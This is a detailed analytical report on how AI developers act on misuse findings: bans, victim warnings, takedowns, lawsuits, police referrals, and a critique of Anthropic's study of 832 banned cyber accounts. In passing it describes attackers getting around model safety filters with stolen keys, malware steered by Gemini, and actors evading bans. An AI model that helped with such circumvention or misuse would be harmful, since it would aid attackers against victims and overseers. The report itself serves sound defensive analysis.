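For a developer deciding what to send, the most practical lesson from the interviews is that analysts have little time. Fourteen buyers of expensive services may not represent a small hospital or a social network's enforcement team, but both are likely to be short of staff too. If a list of addresses arrives without dates or context, the recipient has to repeat the developer's review, which in the example above took up the last days when the addresses were useful.

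## What operational findings lead to: bans, warnings, police referrals and lawsuits

Once investigators understand a case, the developer can close the accounts and adjust its detection systems without asking anyone. Most other actions depend on somebody else, such as a company that has to repair its network or a police force that has to decide whether to investigate. These actions usually need better evidence and take longer.

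| Action | Who decides | Evidence it takes | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | The developer | Use that breaks its terms, even by an unknown person | Minutes to days |
| New detection rule | The developer | A trait that recurs in the actor's requests and seldom in other people's | Days |
| Revoked key | The key's owner or the developer | Signs that a stranger is using it | Minutes, once someone notices |
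| Warning to a victim | The developer | A plausible sign of a break-in and a way to reach the victim | Hours to days |
| Takedown by a partner | The partner, under its own rules | Something the partner can check on its own platform | Days to weeks |
| Civil suit | A judge | Proof that the defendants harmed the company | Months |
| Police referral | The developer refers, and the police decide what to do | A credible danger to somebody, or a crime | Hours in an emergency |

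### Bans, detection rules and revoked keys

A ban takes the least evidence because the developer doesn't have to know who the user is. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning a group of Korean-language accounts that were developing malware, even though it could not confirm that the activity was North Korean. The activity looked North Korean and overlapped with a campaign against foreign embassies in South Korea that the security firm Trellix had described. In another case the evidence was unusually direct, because someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

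Requests that could be innocent, such as translations or small changes to code, are harder to judge. OpenAI calls these a "gray zone" and says it judges patterns of behaviour instead of single exchanges. This protects ordinary users but delays bans, since a pattern only appears after the actor has used the model for a while.

A mistaken detection rule can do more damage than a mistaken ban because it affects everyone whose requests match it, not just one customer. Developers can test a new rule on past traffic before using it to close accounts, if they have kept enough of that traffic. After banning the students and others in GTG-10007, Anthropic added monitoring to find and ban related activity, but it doesn't say whether this has caught anybody.

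Revoking a stolen key is simple for the developer, but the customer's own products stop working until it installs a new one. Revocation also may not end the attacker's access. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates created new credentials inside their victims' systems to keep access after the victims changed the old ones. Fake AI resellers whose software steals customers' logins can also receive the new session after a reset, so in those cases revocation works only after somebody has removed the software from the customer's computer.

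Some malware is designed to keep working after its AI access keys are cancelled. Google Threat Intelligence Group analysed PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sends Gemini a description of what is on the victim's screen and carries out the taps and swipes that the model returns. Its operators can send infected phones a new Gemini key at any time. Google disabled the assets connected with the operators, and its Play Protect service blocks the known versions of the program, which helps victims more than cancelling one key would.

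### Warning victims: GTG-50014

By the time Anthropic banned the accounts of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates it tracks as GTG-50014, the group had stolen a great deal of data. One French-speaking member, known as frkoo, had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that the developers had left there. Most of the confirmed break-ins linked to frkoo relied on these and on other credentials stolen from the code-hosting site GitHub. The group took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. At an airline, it reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

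Many of the victims had no reason to suspect anything. An affiliate broke into one software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the same affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens from over 40 organisations. These tokens let their holder into an account without a password. The owners could cancel the tokens to stop a thief from using them, but only if they knew about the theft. A warning in the first few hours was therefore much more useful than one a month later.

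Anthropic says it banned the accounts, introduced measures to prevent the group from returning, and contacted government authorities, industry partners and victims. It mentions no arrests. It also doesn't say how many victims it reached or how soon, so readers can't tell whether the 200 customers found out in time to protect themselves.

The threshold for a warning can be low because a false one does little harm. A company that receives a false warning spends some hours searching its logs, whereas a person falsely accused by a developer may lose much more. In practice, it is hard to get the right person to believe the warning, because an unexpected email from an AI company about a break-in, asking for an urgent reply, looks very much like phishing.

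Warning individuals is harder still. In the Cambodian dating scam described earlier, OpenAI found reports in which the scammers had ChatGPT list each target's identity, his status and the final sum they hoped to take from him, which they called the "kill" value. Anyone with such a list could try to reach the men before they made the last payment. OpenAI's account mentions cooperation with industry and the authorities, but no contact with the targets. The lists may not have contained usable contact details, and a man might not believe a stranger who told him that his girlfriend didn't exist.

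When nobody knows the victims' names, the alternative is a public alert. A second Cambodian group posed as law firms that could recover money lost to fraud, and charged fraud victims upfront fees. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms issued public warnings.

### The exploit that Google intercepted

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that attacks a software flaw the maker has no fix for, usually because the maker doesn't know the flaw exists. Several well-known criminal groups planned to use this one against many targets at once.

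The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. The tool asked for a second proof of identity after the password, but its developers had made an exception for cases they assumed were safe, and the exploit used that exception. An attacker still needed a valid password, which limits the damage, although criminals can buy stolen passwords in bulk.

Google was highly confident that the criminals had used a model to help find the flaw and write the exploit. The code contained long, textbook-style explanatory notes and a severity score that nobody had assigned to the flaw. Google did not think the model was Gemini, so it had no account to ban. Instead, it reported the flaw to the maker of the affected tool.

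For this kind of finding, telling the software's maker is better than a ban, because a fix protects everyone who installs it, whichever model the attackers used and however many accounts they have. But some users never install updates, and other criminals can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. The caution is justified, since nobody can know how the planned attack would have gone. But Google can point to a working exploit, a plan to use it and a step that blocks it, which is much more than developers can usually offer to show that they prevented harm. Google did not name the tool, so outsiders can't estimate how many computers were at risk.

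### Takedowns by partners

A social network or hosting company that receives a developer's findings decides for itself whether to act. It can't see the prompts, so it has to find signs of deception on its own service. Meta gave OpenAI the original lead on a Russian operation that posted about African politics, and Meta itself banned the operation's Facebook pages. The pages posed as local news outlets, but their transparency settings listed administrators in Russia and Ukraine.

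Some partners act without help from AI companies. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published by OpenAI in June 2026, describes two groups of Chinese accounts, one of which was connected to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. X appears to have suspended some of those accounts independently, before OpenAI published its assessment.

The other group, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", wrote English comments blaming AI data centres for high electricity bills. It probably worked for a private company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. The operators expect takedowns. One work report they uploaded to ChatGPT analysed Facebook's rules and recommended keeping backup accounts and separating the activity of different accounts, so that Facebook would not notice the coordination.

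Scammers also have to explain takedowns to their targets. One Cambodian group texted random Americans, including an OpenAI investigator, and invited them to WhatsApp groups about investing, where about half a dozen accounts discussed their profits with an "expert". The scammers had written the whole conversation in Chinese and had ChatGPT translate it in one piece. When WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had made false reports about them, according to OpenAI's October 2025 account. People who already trust the scammers may therefore keep trusting them after a takedown.

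### A civil suit: Storm-2139

Suing is slower, but it gives a company powers it otherwise lacks. Microsoft used them against a network it calls Storm-2139. In July 2024 the company discovered that people were using keys stolen from customers of its Azure OpenAI service, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Some members of the network wrote software that used the stolen keys and got around the safety filters. Others adapted the software and sold it. The buyers often used it to make sexual images of celebrities.

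In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten people, whom it could not yet name, in a federal court in Virginia. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, and the case became public in January 2025. Members of the network then argued in their chat channels about whom Microsoft had identified. Some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others wrote to the lawyers to blame fellow members. The seizure therefore both interrupted the network and produced new evidence about it.

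In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had identified two more in the United States but was withholding their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It also said it was preparing to refer the case to police in several countries.

The suit came about five months after discovery, and the first defendants were named about two months later. That is far too slow to protect the owner of a stolen key, and a defendant in Iran can probably ignore an American judgment. The suit helped mainly by taking the website away and making members afraid of each other. The trade continued, and in 2026 Jet Night was openly selling unlimited access that Google believed depended on stolen keys.

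### Telling the police: Tumbler Ridge

A police referral is the most serious step for the user, because a mistaken one can bring armed officers to the door, whereas a mistaken ban means losing an account. Developers have therefore set a higher threshold for referrals than for bans. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the account of a Canadian teenager whose case met its threshold for a ban but not for a referral.

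On 10 February 2026 the teenager, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to DW, she then killed five children and a teacher at a local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI's software flagged the suspected Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that her conversations described gun violence and that employees discussed whether to contact the Canadian police. 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* reports that OpenAI told a Canadian radio station it had flagged the account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities".

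The fullest official explanation is a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister from Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy. According to O'Leary (2026), the reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her for breaking the rules but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. The RCMP, Canada's federal police force, confirmed that OpenAI contacted the police only after the killings (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

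The letter doesn't quote the conversations, so readers can't judge whether the reviewers misread them or the criteria excluded a case that most people would have reported. The timing suggests that the criteria were at least part of the problem. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may well have been right that an attack wasn't imminent, but a rule that requires imminence will miss people who take months to act.

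#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had already loosened its criteria some months before the letter, after consulting experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Under the new criteria, it can refer users who may be dangerous even if they never mention the target, means and timing of an attack in a conversation. The experts now also help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under these criteria if it had discovered the account in February 2026.

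If OpenAI was using the new criteria before 10 February, as the letter implies, its reviewers could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence, including this one. The letter doesn't mention any such review. OpenAI would have needed to keep the conversations to do this, but a company that decides its threshold was too high has a good reason to look again at the people who fell just below it.

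The ban also failed to keep the teenager off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it missed her second account, which the company found only after her name became public. OpenAI then shared the account with the police. The letter doesn't say what she had used it for.

OpenAI promised the Canadian government several further changes:

- direct contacts with the Canadian police
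- better detection of banned users who come back, with priority for the most dangerous
- regular reviews of the thresholds at which its software flags violence
- referrals to local helplines for users in distress
- transparency about its reports to the police.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

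#### When should a developer call the police?

The main argument for early referral is that the possible harm is irreversible and the developer may be the only one to have seen the warning. The police can also combine the warning with information the developer lacks, such as earlier calls to the same address or guns registered there. A ban does not alert the police, and it may make things worse because the developer stops seeing what the user writes.

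Police referrals can also do harm. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, including violent fantasies and thoughts of suicide. If they expect a visit from the police, some will stop, and lose any help the model might have given them or persuaded them to seek. Others who write such things are working on novels or trying to shock. The developer may also have the wrong name or address for a user. And a referral rule written for Canada could be dangerous in a country whose police persecute dissidents.

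False alarms would be common even with careful reviewers. Suppose that in one year they read 10,000 accounts with disturbing conversations about violence, and five of the users will go on to attack someone. With a strict threshold, the reviewers might refer 100 accounts to the police, including one of the five. With a looser one, they might refer 2,000, including four. The looser threshold finds three more attackers but requires 1,900 more referrals, or more than 600 for each. Some of the four would attack anyway, because the police often can't do much about a person who hasn't yet committed a crime.

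Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what a referral involves. It would be hard to defend sending armed officers to 2,000 homes, but much easier to defend sending 2,000 notes to a specialist unit that could check its records and dismiss most of them without contacting anyone. These figures are invented, but if OpenAI keeps its promise of transparency about referrals, Canadians may eventually be able to replace them with real ones.

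On balance, the new criteria are better than the old ones. A person planning a murder has no particular reason to tell a chatbot the date, and a human reviewer still helps decide whether to refer an account. It is unclear how many innocent people OpenAI will now report, or whether those people will ever learn of it.

### What bans achieve

OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing, and October 2025. The only newer total, 30, comes from CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations*. It counts only the influence operations OpenAI had studied since early 2024, so it doesn't mean that the overall total has fallen.

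Both numbers count networks regardless of size or effect, so neither measures harm. OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, whose six categories describe how far the content spreads. "Data Center Bandwagon" was in Category One, because its posts stayed on one platform and most got little or no response. In October 2026 OpenAI banned its first Category Five operation, a Russian one that it called "Dark Clark". According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators ran a sham research centre that hired people in Latin America, who interviewed experts and wrote reports without knowing whom they worked for. The campaign probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly.

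The "Dark Clark" ban is more important than the one on the electricity comments, but it came too late to prevent the effects that made it important. The same is true of OpenAI's ban, at the same time, of an Iranian operation that had placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real publications since July 2025, under the names of seven nonexistent journalists. Closing the ChatGPT accounts does not remove those articles. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI did pass information on both operations to the authorities.

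The operators' own figures are also a poor measure of harm. The "Dark Clark" team asked ChatGPT to find incidents in Latin America that the team could take credit for, and the Iranian team inflated its results with misleading calculations. A developer that added up such claims to show how much harm its bans had stopped would be relying on the operators' self-promotion.

#### Actors who return

Many banned actors start again. OpenAI writes that scam centres very often try to restart after a ban, with some changes to their behaviour. Some told ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many people take as a sign of AI writing.

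The best-documented case of a return is "Stop News", a Russian operation probably run by a marketing company. OpenAI first exposed it in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI reported banning a new set of accounts that wrote for the same fake African and British news outlets. By then the operators were also making short videos with an AI-generated newsreader, apparently using other companies' tools.

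The new version had little success. In August 2025 its main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its videos did somewhat better, and 50 of them had about 255,000 views on YouTube, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had cited or reshared them. The first ban may not explain this, because the operation may never have had much of an audience. OpenAI had originally rated it Category Three, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Researchers later found that these partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add their own articles to the sites.

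#### Moving to another model

A banned actor can also go to another developer. In early 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation on Claude, and OpenAI linked it to an actor it had banned the year before under the name "A2Z". OpenAI could do this only because Anthropic had published the details. The Chinese phishing group whose ChatGPT account used an email address also found in an attack asked how to automate its work with DeepSeek, but OpenAI doesn't know whether it did so. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead, apparently with Chinese models, after ChatGPT refused to plan it.

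There is some evidence that bans do hinder the groups they target. The Chinese groups in the June 2026 report used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on China, although capable Chinese models were freely available to them. OpenAI could not tell why. If the groups thought ChatGPT wrote better English, losing it was a setback, at least until they got new accounts.

How much a ban prevents depends on how long the banned operation takes to get new accounts. Suppose a scam centre defrauds ten people a day with a model's help and seven without it, and needs six days to get working accounts after a ban. The ban prevents 18 frauds. If the developer bans the centre again after every two weeks of use, it prevents about 330 of the 3,650 frauds the centre would otherwise commit in a year, or 9%. If a messaging service also removed the centre's groups each time, and the centre could defraud nobody for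 those six days, the share would rise to 30%. Repeated bans are worthwhile, but they prevent much more fraud when partners act at the same time.

The difference between ten and seven is the actor's uplift, and it varies a lot. In October 2025, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the hackers it banned any new capability. The hackers had mostly used the models to save time and avoid language mistakes, so losing ChatGPT would not have held them back much. Banning a lone operator who uses a model to do a whole team's work, like the hacktivist GTG-50029, could prevent much more, unless another capable model is available.

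OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't account for how many people each use affects. One scammer's message can go to hundreds of people, while one check usually protects a single person, who may have been suspicious already.

A developer could learn more by recording how long each banned actor took to return and what happened to its activity elsewhere in the meantime. Similar evidence exists for the "Stop News" operation. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign propaganda, observed that the operation used drastically fewer AI-generated images after Meta and OpenAI published their findings, and OpenAI saw the same change in its own data. The operation continued, with fewer images and more text.

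## Counting across cases: a study of 832 banned accounts

A count of bans can't show whether misuse is becoming more dangerous. Published cases can't either, because developers publish the ones that stand out. Anthropic says the operations in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. If these operations look worse than the cases it published a year earlier, attackers may have become more dangerous, or investigators may have had more cases to choose from.

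Analysts can reduce this problem by turning cases into data. They choose cases by a rule instead of by how interesting they are, and describe each one in the same vocabulary, a step called coding. They can then score the cases and compare time periods.

Analysts usually describe computer attacks using ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE. It divides an attack into 14 tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting into a network or taking data out of it. Each tactic contains techniques for achieving that aim, many of which have sub-techniques. If one investigator notes that an attacker "listed the staff logins" and another that an attacker "pulled the user directory", an analyst can code both as Account Discovery and count them together.

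### The 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) applied this method to a year of Anthropic's cases. In *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, a commentary from the security firm Vectra AI, Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) called the result the clearest public account so far of what attackers ask a model to do.

The study covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its investigators' work. It banned more accounts during the year, but Guru and her co-authors kept only those whose activity was detailed enough to code. They wrote a summary of each account, picked out the methods it described and matched them to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, which covered 482 techniques and sub-techniques across all 14 tactics.

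The accounts averaged 16.7 observations each. Since the median account used 16 different techniques, an observation seems to mean that one account used one technique at least once. An account that asked for a single malicious program would then count the same under malware development as an account that asked for a hundred.

It is also unclear whether Guru and colleagues counted accounts or people. They use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably and don't explain how they counted actors with several accounts. This could matter, because one Iranian actor described earlier used 16. If each half of the study had 416 accounts, 16 accounts from one person would make up almost 4% of a half.

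### Why the ARiES score adds

Anthropic gave each account a score from 0 to 100 on a scale of its own, the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. The score has three parts:

- Threat (up to 35 points) covers how clear the actor's malicious intent is, how skilled the actor seems, what other intelligence exists about the actor, and how the account tries to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how much the model could contribute to the harm and which interface the actor used. Coding agents and the API score highest because they make it easier to automate an attack.
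- Impact (up to 30 points) covers the actual or possible consequences, as judged by Anthropic's classifiers and investigators.

The total puts an account in one of four tiers: low, medium, high or critical.

Security specialists traditionally calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact, so if any of them is zero, the risk is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, but Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts deserve a defender's attention. They give two examples of accounts that deserve it but would score zero. In the first, a novice experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The novice has no malicious intent, but the developer needs to know that its model can do this. In the second, someone with obvious criminal intent has built working malware but investigators have found no victim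 yet, which is the best time to intervene.

The table compares the two methods. The points are invented, and the product is scaled so that full marks on all three parts give 100.

| Account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who makes a self-spreading exploit by accident | 0 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 0 |
| Criminal with working malware and no known victim | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
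| Small-time intruder, moderate on everything | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 9 |
| Skilled intruder inside a victim's network | 28 | 30 | 24 | 82 | 55 |

Scoring by addition has a drawback. The study acknowledges that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. In the table, the novice and the small-time intruder both score 45, although only one of them is trying to harm anyone.

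The average ARiES score can also rise between two periods even if the same people make the same requests. If a new model can do more harm than the old one, the vulnerability part of the score rises by a similar amount for everyone who uses it, including people with weak intent and no victims. Multiplying the parts would leave many of those accounts near zero.

### What the accounts used Claude for

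Most of the activity was preparation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that 560 accounts used Claude to develop malware, compared with 54 that used it for lateral movement (going from one computer to others inside a victim's network).

| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
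| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or evading security software | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

These shares describe how often attackers used Claude for each activity, not how often they did it. An intruder who has Claude write a password stealer and then moves through the network without its help counts only as a malware developer. Lateral movement may therefore be rare in the data because few of these people got into a network, or because those who did didn't need Claude once inside.

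Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. The 54 accounts involved in it averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for all 832. Some of this difference is probably built into the scale, because someone moving through a network has a victim, which raises the impact score, and almost certainly has malicious intent. Other late-stage techniques, such as extracting stored passwords from a computer's memory, were three to five times as common among the highest-scoring accounts as in the whole group. Fewer than 12 accounts used Claude for remote logins to other machines, so the comparison for that technique depends on a handful of cases.

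The number of techniques was much less informative. GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that ran largely on AI agents, scored the full 100 points with 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 stood out because a framework connected its techniques and let Claude move from one to the next. ATT&CK had no entry for such a framework. All 13,873 observations fitted the catalogue only because the coders recorded each step of an automated attack and left out the automation.

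### Skill and risk

Guru and colleagues found that an actor's technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of its threat score. The score includes skill, so they removed it before calculating the correlation, which was r = 0.28. Squaring this gives the share of variation the two have in common, about 8%.

They also checked whether skill explained which accounts ranked highest. When they left skill out, the first six accounts stayed in the same order, and the old and new rankings of all 832 agreed closely (rank correlation 0.96, where 1 means identical). The number of techniques an account used was no better a guide than skill (r = 0.27). The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

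Anthropic concludes that AI now does technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves, and that defenders should therefore stop using an actor's skill to decide whom to worry about. This is plausible, and lone operators such as the hacktivist GTG-50029 fit it. But the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it looks, for two reasons.

Measurement error is one reason the true correlation may be higher than 0.28. Claude graded each actor's skill from the prompts and the tools, and it will sometimes have been wrong. An expert in a hurry types short, careless requests, and a beginner may paste in requests an expert wrote. Random errors make a correlation look smaller than it is. If 60% of the variation in the skill grades were real and the rest error, and the same were true of the other score, the true correlation would be 0.28 ÷ √(0.6 × 0.6), or about 0.47.

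The other is how accounts got into the study. Thousands of unskilled people probably ask a chatbot for a virus, get nowhere and never come to an investigator's attention. The unskilled people among the 832 had done something serious enough to get banned and detailed enough to code. The study therefore leaves out the unskilled, harmless people who would have made skill and risk correlate. The most skilled attackers may also be missing, if they were careful enough to avoid detection.

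The study also treats a high score as a sign of large uplift, but an expert intruder who uses Claude to save an afternoon could score 80 even though the attack would have gone ahead without it.

### The rise from 33.5% to 56.1%

The most widely quoted result is that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues took this to suggest that AI is helping attackers conduct more sophisticated operations more easily. Anthropic's shorter account more cautiously calls the rise "evidence consistent with" AI raising the threat level of attackers.

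Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference of 22.6 percentage points. If each half contained 416 accounts, random variation would normally move the difference by about 7 points in either direction.

However, almost all the accounts rated "medium risk or above" were medium risk. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which used the first 11 months of the same data, reports that fewer than 1% of 793 actors, or at most seven, were in the high or critical tiers. The trend therefore reflects a shift from low to medium risk, and the published results don't show whether the number of the most dangerous actors grew.

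The boundary between low and medium also falls in the middle of the data, where many accounts have similar scores. If the scores in each half follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of only about 6 points in the average would increase the share above the boundary from 33.5% to 56.1%.

#### The missing denominator

The study begins its findings by claiming that more actors are using AI for cyber operations, but its evidence is a share, which can rise while the number falls. If Anthropic had banned 500 such accounts in the first half and 250 in the second, the reported shares would mean that the number at medium risk or above fell from 168 to 140.

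Readers would need the total number of banned accounts in each half, including those that lacked the detail for coding, to judge whether misuse grew. They would also need to compare any increase with the growth in the number of people using Claude. If riskier accounts doubled while users tripled, there would be more misuse, which matters to victims, but an individual user would be less likely to be an attacker.

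#### Could better detection explain the rise?

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the trend. One can calculate how much detection would have had to improve to produce the whole rise alone.

The calculation is easier with odds than with percentages. The odds are the number of riskier accounts (medium or above) for every less risky one. An account appears in the study only if Anthropic detects it, bans it and finds enough detail to code, so

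odds in the study = odds among all the attackers using Claude × (chance that a riskier account gets into the study ÷ chance that a less risky one does)

The odds in the study rose from 33.5 ÷ 66.5 = 0.504 in the first half to 56.1 ÷ 43.9 = 1.278 in the second, a factor of 1.278 ÷ 0.504 = 2.54. If the mix of attackers didn't change, the ratio in brackets must have risen by the same factor. That means riskier accounts' chance of getting into the study, relative to that of the rest, would have to have become about 2.5 times as large.

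This can happen in several ways. In the table below, 2,000 attackers use Claude in each half, and 670 of them (33.5%) are riskier in both.

| | Chance a riskier account gets in | Chance a less risky one gets in | Accounts in the study | Share riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 10% | 10% | 67 and 133 | 33.5% |
| Second half, if Anthropic gets better at catching riskier accounts | 25.4% | 10% | 170 and 133 | 56% |
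| Second half, if Anthropic spends less time on minor accounts | 10% | 3.9% | 67 and 52 | 56% |
| Second half, if both happen to a lesser extent | 16% | 6.3% | 107 and 84 | 56% |

A general improvement in detection would not be enough. If Anthropic became twice as good at catching everybody, the share would stay the same.

A factor of 2.5 is large, but it could build up over more than one stage. If riskier accounts became 1.6 times as likely to be caught, relative to the others, and 1.6 times as likely to leave enough detail for coding, the combined factor would be 2.56. Anthropic also detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025, almost exactly at the midpoint of the study, and its investigators presumably knew better afterwards what to look for. The accounts came from both automated flags and investigations, so if investigations supplied more of them in the second half, serious cases would be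 overrepresented.

I don't expect changes in detection to explain the whole increase, but even a partial effect could change the conclusion. If the two kinds of account were equally easy to catch at first and the factor had then risen by a factor of 1.5, the true share would have gone from 33.5% to 46%. If it had doubled, the true share would have reached only 39%. A rise to 46% would still be worrying, but a rise to 39% would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in who uses Claude.

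#### What the techniques show

If attackers really had become more dangerous, their methods should have changed too, but they changed only slightly. Between the two halves, account discovery rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. All four changes suggest more work inside victims' networks, which supports Anthropic's reading. But Guru and colleagues report that the most common techniques and their frequency changed little, and that the median account used 16 techniques in both halves.

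The study attributes the growth in risk mainly to late-stage work such as lateral movement and password theft. But much of the increase must have come from parts of the score other than lateral movement. If the accounts were split evenly between the two halves of the year, about 94 more accounts were at medium risk or above in the second half, while only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement in the entire year.

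### Coding agents and better models

One possible explanation for the rise in the average score is the change in interface. Claude Code was new when the study began, and 80% of the accounts used it at some point. Use of a coding agent scores higher than use of the chat window, so if attackers adopted Claude Code as quickly as other programmers did, the average score would have risen even if their aims had not changed.

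Guru and colleagues argue that the interface can't have made much difference, because accounts that used only the chat window, only the API or only coding agents had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. However, at most a fifth of the accounts, or about 166, never used Claude Code, and a comparison among small groups can miss a gap of a few points. A six-point gap could be enough, as the bell-curve example showed.

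Coding agents also leave more detailed records. In a chat window, an attacker asks for a script, copies it and runs it somewhere Anthropic can't see. In Claude Code, the agent runs the commands itself, and the log shows the victim's machines and the results. More of these accounts would then have enough detail for analysts to label the techniques used, and more late-stage activity would be visible. But the median stayed at 16 techniques, which is some evidence against this explanation, because more detailed records should produce longer lists.

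The models also improved. In an interview reported in CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Jacob Klein, who co-wrote the study, said that models a year earlier would have been worse at tasks such as optimising a drone's software. A rise caused by better models would be a real increase in danger, but it would call for a different response from one caused by more malicious users. A developer could address it through what it allows each new model to do.

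### When the developer does the scoring

Anthropic chose the accounts, designed the scale, set the boundaries between the tiers and supplied the model that graded skill. Its classifiers also contributed to the impact score. Outsiders have the method and the totals but not the account summaries, so they can't score the accounts themselves.

Anthropic sells a safety-conscious model, so it may benefit from showing that the threat is serious and that it is watching, but it also has reasons not to advertise that criminals find its product increasingly useful. A more ordinary problem is that Anthropic may have updated its classifiers during the year, in which case the same behaviour could have received more impact points in February 2026 than in May 2025. Guru and colleagues don't say whether the same versions of Claude and the classifiers scored both halves.

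Anthropic tested how much the ranking depended on skill, and it could test the other doubtful parts the same way, by recalculating the two shares without the interface points and again without the classifier scores. If the share still rose by around 20 points each time, the objections about scoring would be much weaker.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) points out a different limitation, that the most capable attackers may deliberately use open models or another provider, where Anthropic can't see them. The firm concludes that the data probably understate what those attackers do. That is reasonable for any one point in time, but the trend could be distorted in either direction. Skilled attackers may have left Claude after Anthropic publicised GTG-1002, which would hide part of a real rise. They may also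 have come to Claude because it had become better at programming, in which case a rise in the data would reflect attackers changing providers rather than a growing danger.

The same caution applies to the fall in phishing. Mishcon de Reya thinks attackers may have moved on to more important uses of AI, but they may instead have stopped using Claude for phishing, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing email.

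### How Verizon used the data

Verizon, the American telecommunications company, has published a report on data breaches for 19 years. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 security incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches. Nearly a hundred organisations contributed data, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate breaches. Verizon's data therefore shows attacks from the victims' side, and the report compares it with Anthropic's.

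Phishing made up 44% of the techniques Claude had helped with for getting into a network. In Verizon's breach data, though, attackers got in by phishing 16% of the time, the same as a year earlier and little changed for several years. Verizon suggests that AI may help less experienced groups write better English without making their emails more successful against companies. It adds that AI may have made fraud against individuals, which its report doesn't cover, more successful. *Autonomous Adversaries*, by researchers at the security company Splunk, likewise suggests that writing and sending phishing emails was never much of a bottleneck for attackers.

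Verizon also tested whether attackers were using AI for unusual methods. MITRE lists the known malicious programs and hacking tools that use each technique. Verizon looked up every technique used by the accounts Anthropic had banned and counted the tools listed for each. The median was 55 tools, and under 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known tool or none. Verizon concluded that AI mainly helps attackers do familiar things faster and on a larger scale, so defenders don't yet need an entirely new approach.

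This is good evidence that most AI-assisted work was routine, but it can't rule out new methods. The test could only find techniques already listed in ATT&CK, as Verizon acknowledges, and the feature that made GTG-1002 remarkable wasn't listed. Verizon also warned that its assessment might be obsolete by the time the report came out.

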